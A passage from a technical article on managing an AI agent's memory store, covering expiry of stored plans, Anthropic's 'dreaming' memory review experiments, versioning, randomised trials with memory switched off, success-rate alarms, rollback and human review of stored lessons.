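where n is the number of times the agent has reused the plan, v is a temporary bonus for new plans, Δt is the time since the last use, and K is the number of failed checks. T is the idle time after which the middle factor drops to one half, and it grows with use. The constants β and γ set how sharply idleness and failures count. With γ = 1, two failed checks cut a plan's value to a third. When the store is full, the system normally deletes the plans with the lowest values.

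Mi and colleagues report an average gain of 18.0% in success rate on a benchmark of Android tasks, but the whole system produced that gain, so the expiry rule may have contributed little.

In many jobs, lack of use is a poor sign that a stored item is wrong. An expense assistant uses its year-end rules once a year, and a warning about duplicate payments may matter only once. An operator could set review dates for facts that change, such as spending limits, and exempt rare but serious warnings from expiry. Archiving an item is also safer than deleting it, because automatic deletion did harm in earlier experiments when it relied on unreliable verdicts.

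Reviewing memory also means combining items. Letta tested this by giving models a memory with three dated corrections about office orders, then a new complaint. Fable 5 replaced the corrections with a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth correction.

### Dreaming

Anthropic calls this kind of offline review "dreaming". Between tasks, a model rereads old transcripts, checks the notes against them, corrects mistakes and reorganises what it keeps. The company divides an agent's memory into four layers. Transcripts record what happened, notes hold what the agent thought worth keeping, and wikis or similar structures link notes by subject. The fourth is a short text that the scaffold loads at the start of every session.

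The top layer has to stay short because it takes up room in every session, and any mistake in it affects every session. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which is an index to the rest of its memory.

Anthropic designed and ran these experiments itself, and it sells Claude, the hosted agents and the dreaming feature. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives a detailed account in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026).

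One experiment compared the notes of two models after about 10,000 steps of the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, including one for every battle, item and character it met, and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had written ten files and won four badges. It recorded plans and rules it had tested, and left out whatever the screen already showed, such as its money and position. After seven failed throws at one Pokémon, for example, it noted that changing the rhythm of its button presses had worked.

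Sonnet 3.7's notes hindered it. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. But Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have got further with any notes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the smaller memory helped. Giving each model the other's notes would be a better test.

The evidence that dreaming can correct a mistake is more direct, though it comes from one case. Claude had noted that a building stood east of a mountain when it stood to the west. Misled, it fell three times down a ledge that took it back the way it had come, and it did not reach the next city. Anthropic then ran a dreaming session on the same memory folder. Claude found the contradiction in the transcripts and rewrote the note, and with the corrected note it reached the city.

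For a larger test, Anthropic used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had acquired. Opus 5 agents built a wiki from the files over 128 dreaming sessions, and Anthropic then scored answers to 25 questions by the share of grading criteria they met. Answers scored 53% with search alone and 61% with both search and the wiki. Adding the wiki also reduced token use by about 20,000 per question. With the wiki alone, answers scored at most 48%.

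With only 25 questions, the eight-point difference could be due to chance. If the difference had a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, its standard error would be 6 points. The wiki also has to save more tokens than the dreaming uses. If each dreaming session used a million tokens, it would take 6,400 questions to save that many. And since the agents built the wiki from company documents, the result is only weak evidence about the value of lessons from past tasks.

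A wiki helped more on 24 questions about company mergers, where over half the answers drew on several files. It scored 87%, against 73% for search. On another legal task, where most answers were in single files, it brought no clear benefit. In a third case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki without summarising them.

Dreaming can also lose information. On a contract task, several agents wrote to one shared table and overwrote each other's entries, so the resulting brief covered 41 of 57 required facts. After Claude revised the instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract, the brief covered all 57. Claude revised the instructions after studying its failures on this same task, so the perfect score may not carry over to other contracts.

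### Versions and tests before use

Dreaming can change hundreds of items at once, so the operator needs a copy of the memory store from before each session. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for its hosted agents, every change to a memory creates a permanent version, and the operator can restore the store to any earlier point. *AI Learning*, a set of workshop notes, describes how a dreaming session writes its results to a new store and leaves the old one in place. The operator checks the new store before switching new sessions to it. Anyone who keeps memories as text files can do much the same with ordinary version control. The saved version should also record the model, scaffold and retrieval settings.

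A practical schedule lets the agent write to a candidate store during the week while live tasks use the last approved one. The operator then runs frozen-store tests on the candidate, including the safety tests described earlier, and approves or rejects it. The drawback is that the agent can't use a lesson learned on Monday in live tasks until the next release. A person can add urgent facts by hand, such as a changed spending limit.

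These tests catch large failures better than small ones. Suppose the operator has 200 test tasks and, as on AppWorld, about 19% of them change outcome between identical runs. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then √38 ≈ 6.2 tasks, or 3.1 percentage points. A candidate that makes the agent three points worse will usually pass.

Small losses can add up across releases. If the rule is to accept any version that isn't clearly worse than the previous one, ten releases that each score one point lower than the last will all pass, leaving the agent ten points worse. The operator should therefore also compare every candidate with a fixed reference version. Errors that must never happen, such as paying a claim twice, need their own test cases, which every version has to pass.

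### Switching memory off for some live tasks

Test tasks slowly stop resembling real work, so the operator also needs to measure the gain on live traffic with a randomised trial. Before each task, the scaffold randomly allows or blocks the agent's access to its store, and the operator later compares the success rates with and without access.

Suppose the agent gets 2,000 tasks in a month, works on 200 of them without memory, and succeeds about 80% of the time. The standard error of the difference is

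√(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,800) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points, so only a measured gain of about 6 points or more stands out from chance. A true gain of 6 points would reach that level only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true gain has to be about 8.4 points.

Switching memory off more often gives a sharper answer but costs users more. This table assumes 2,000 tasks and a store that really adds 5 points:

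| Share of tasks without memory | Standard error (points) | Smallest gain that stands out (points) | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1 | 8.0 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 50 |

Ten months at 10% would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points, but the result would be an average over the different memory stores the agent had in that time. That would be enough to show whether memory has been worth having over the whole period, but not whether memory is still worth having.

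The number of tasks people can grade may limit the trial more than the number the agent handles. If people can grade only 100 tasks from each group, the standard error is 5.7 points regardless of how many tasks the agent handled. The graders shouldn't know which tasks the agent did with memory, and an unanswered message shouldn't count as a success.

Ten extra failures may be acceptable when the work is reversible. Users will be more annoyed if the assistant forgets their names and preferences, so the operator can leave personal settings on and switch off only learned lessons. The operator can also exempt high-risk tasks, but the measured gain then doesn't apply to them. If a user retries a failed task with memory, the comparison should still count the first attempt. When one user's tasks build on one another, the operator should randomize by project rather than by task and calculate clustered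 standard errors.

The operator also has to decide whether to add lessons from tasks done without memory to the store. Leaving them out wastes a tenth of the agent's experience. Including them doesn't spoil the comparison, because the agent never reads the store during those tasks. No stored lesson influenced these tasks, so they can't pass on a mistake from the store, and they may reveal a better method that the agent no longer tries when it uses memory.

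Mi and colleagues use this idea deliberately. With a small probability, their agent ignores a stored plan and attempts the step from scratch. If it succeeds with fewer actions, the new plan replaces the old one. It seems best to let such tasks add to the store, labeled as run without memory. But a single quick success may be luck, so it is safer to test the new plan a few times before discarding the old one.

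### An alarm on recent results

A monthly trial is too slow to catch a sudden failure, so the operator can also track the success rate over the last 200 tasks and set an alarm for when it falls too low. If the normal rate is 80%, the standard error over 200 tasks is 2.8 points, and an alarm set three standard errors below normal would go off at about 71.5%.

If the true rate falls to 70%, the first full window after the fall has a little over a two-in-three chance of triggering this alarm. If the rate falls to 40%, the window typically reaches the limit sooner, after about 43 tasks.

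Other settings trade speed against false alarms. These figures assume independent tasks and a check after every task:

| Window and limit | Alarm at or below | Chance that the first full window after a fall to 70% triggers it | False alarms at a steady 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 3 standard errors | 68.0% | 37% | about 1 in 5,000 tasks |
| 200 tasks, 2 standard errors | 74.3% | 90% | about 1 in 2,000 tasks |
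| 200 tasks, 3 standard errors | 71.5% | 70% | about 1 in 12,000 tasks |
| 400 tasks, 3 standard errors | 74.0% | 96% | about 1 in 25,000 tasks |

The 400-task window looks best, but it takes twice as long to fill. Two hundred tasks after the fall, half its results are still from before, and it has only about a 34% chance of being at or below the limit. An agent with 2,000 tasks a month would set off a false alarm about once a month with the two-standard-error limit and about twice a year with the three-standard-error limit at the same window length. Real tasks often arrive in batches of similar tasks, which makes false alarms more frequent.

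The normal rate should come from a long, fixed period. If the operator keeps recalculating it from recent months, a slow decline will lower the limit along with the results.

A change in the mix of tasks can trigger the alarm even if the agent handles each kind as well as before. Suppose it succeeds on 85% of routine claims and 60% of foreign ones, and a fifth of all claims are foreign. Its overall success rate is 80%. If a sales conference raises the foreign share to three fifths, the overall rate falls to 70%, although the rate for each kind of claim is unchanged. Separate windows for each kind of task would show that the agent hasn't got worse, as would an overall rate calculated with the usual mix.

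After an alarm, the operator can run the fixed test tasks with the current store, the last good store and an empty one. If the agent does worse than before only with the current store, the store is probably the cause. If it does worse with all three, the model or a tool has probably changed. If it does worse with none of them, the live tasks have probably changed, or the fault affects a kind of task that the tests don't include.

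The size of the store needs watching too, since a store can silently fail to grow, as IBM's did.

### Rolling back

When the current store is causing the problem, the operator stops all writing, points new tasks to the last good version and keeps the faulty one to examine. Serious errors justify doing this before the tests are finished, since switching stores is quick and reversible.

Finding the cause takes longer. If there are eight suspect versions between the last good one and the current one, testing the middle of the remaining range each time narrows them down to one in three rounds. Each round needs enough repeats to distinguish a real difference from noise. Once the version is found, an audit log helps trace the cause. The log in Anthropic's hosted agents shows which agent and session a memory came from.

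A deleted lesson can return from the trajectories it influenced, so the operator should quarantine those trajectories too. The operator can then test the good lessons from the same period and restore them.

Restoring an old store also brings back outdated facts, such as last month's spending limit, and someone has to update them before the agent resumes work. A rollback changes only the agent's future actions, so it can't reverse a duplicate payment or unsend an email.

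### What people add

A person can supply facts that no trajectory contains, such as a policy that changes tomorrow, and can notice that a lesson is wrong even when many tasks seem to support it. IBM's researchers noticed such a lesson, the faulty pagination rule, and rewrote it by hand. theahura reports little benefit from automatically searching session transcripts for ways to improve an agent's context unless a human takes part.

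At three lessons per task and two minutes per lesson, people would need 200 hours to review every lesson from 2,000 tasks. It makes more sense to read the lessons that the agent retrieves most often, those that affect payments or permissions, and a random sample of the rest. The store should mark human corrections so that later reviews can generalise from them but not silently overturn them.

### Evidence from real deployments

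Published results from companies that use agents with memory are mostly single figures in sales material. jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on an Anthropic talk from May 2026, lists a 90% drop in first-pass mistakes at the Japanese retailer Rakuten. According to Inventive HQ, task completion at the legal AI company Harvey rose about sixfold with dreaming in internal tests before the feature launched. Neither account gives the number of tasks, the length of the trial or the results of doing the same work without memory.

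A survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, cited in *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026), found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, discarding it or recovering from errors. MemGuard's stream of 2,294 issues is one of the longest in this literature, yet an agent handling 2,000 tasks a month would get through that many in about five weeks.
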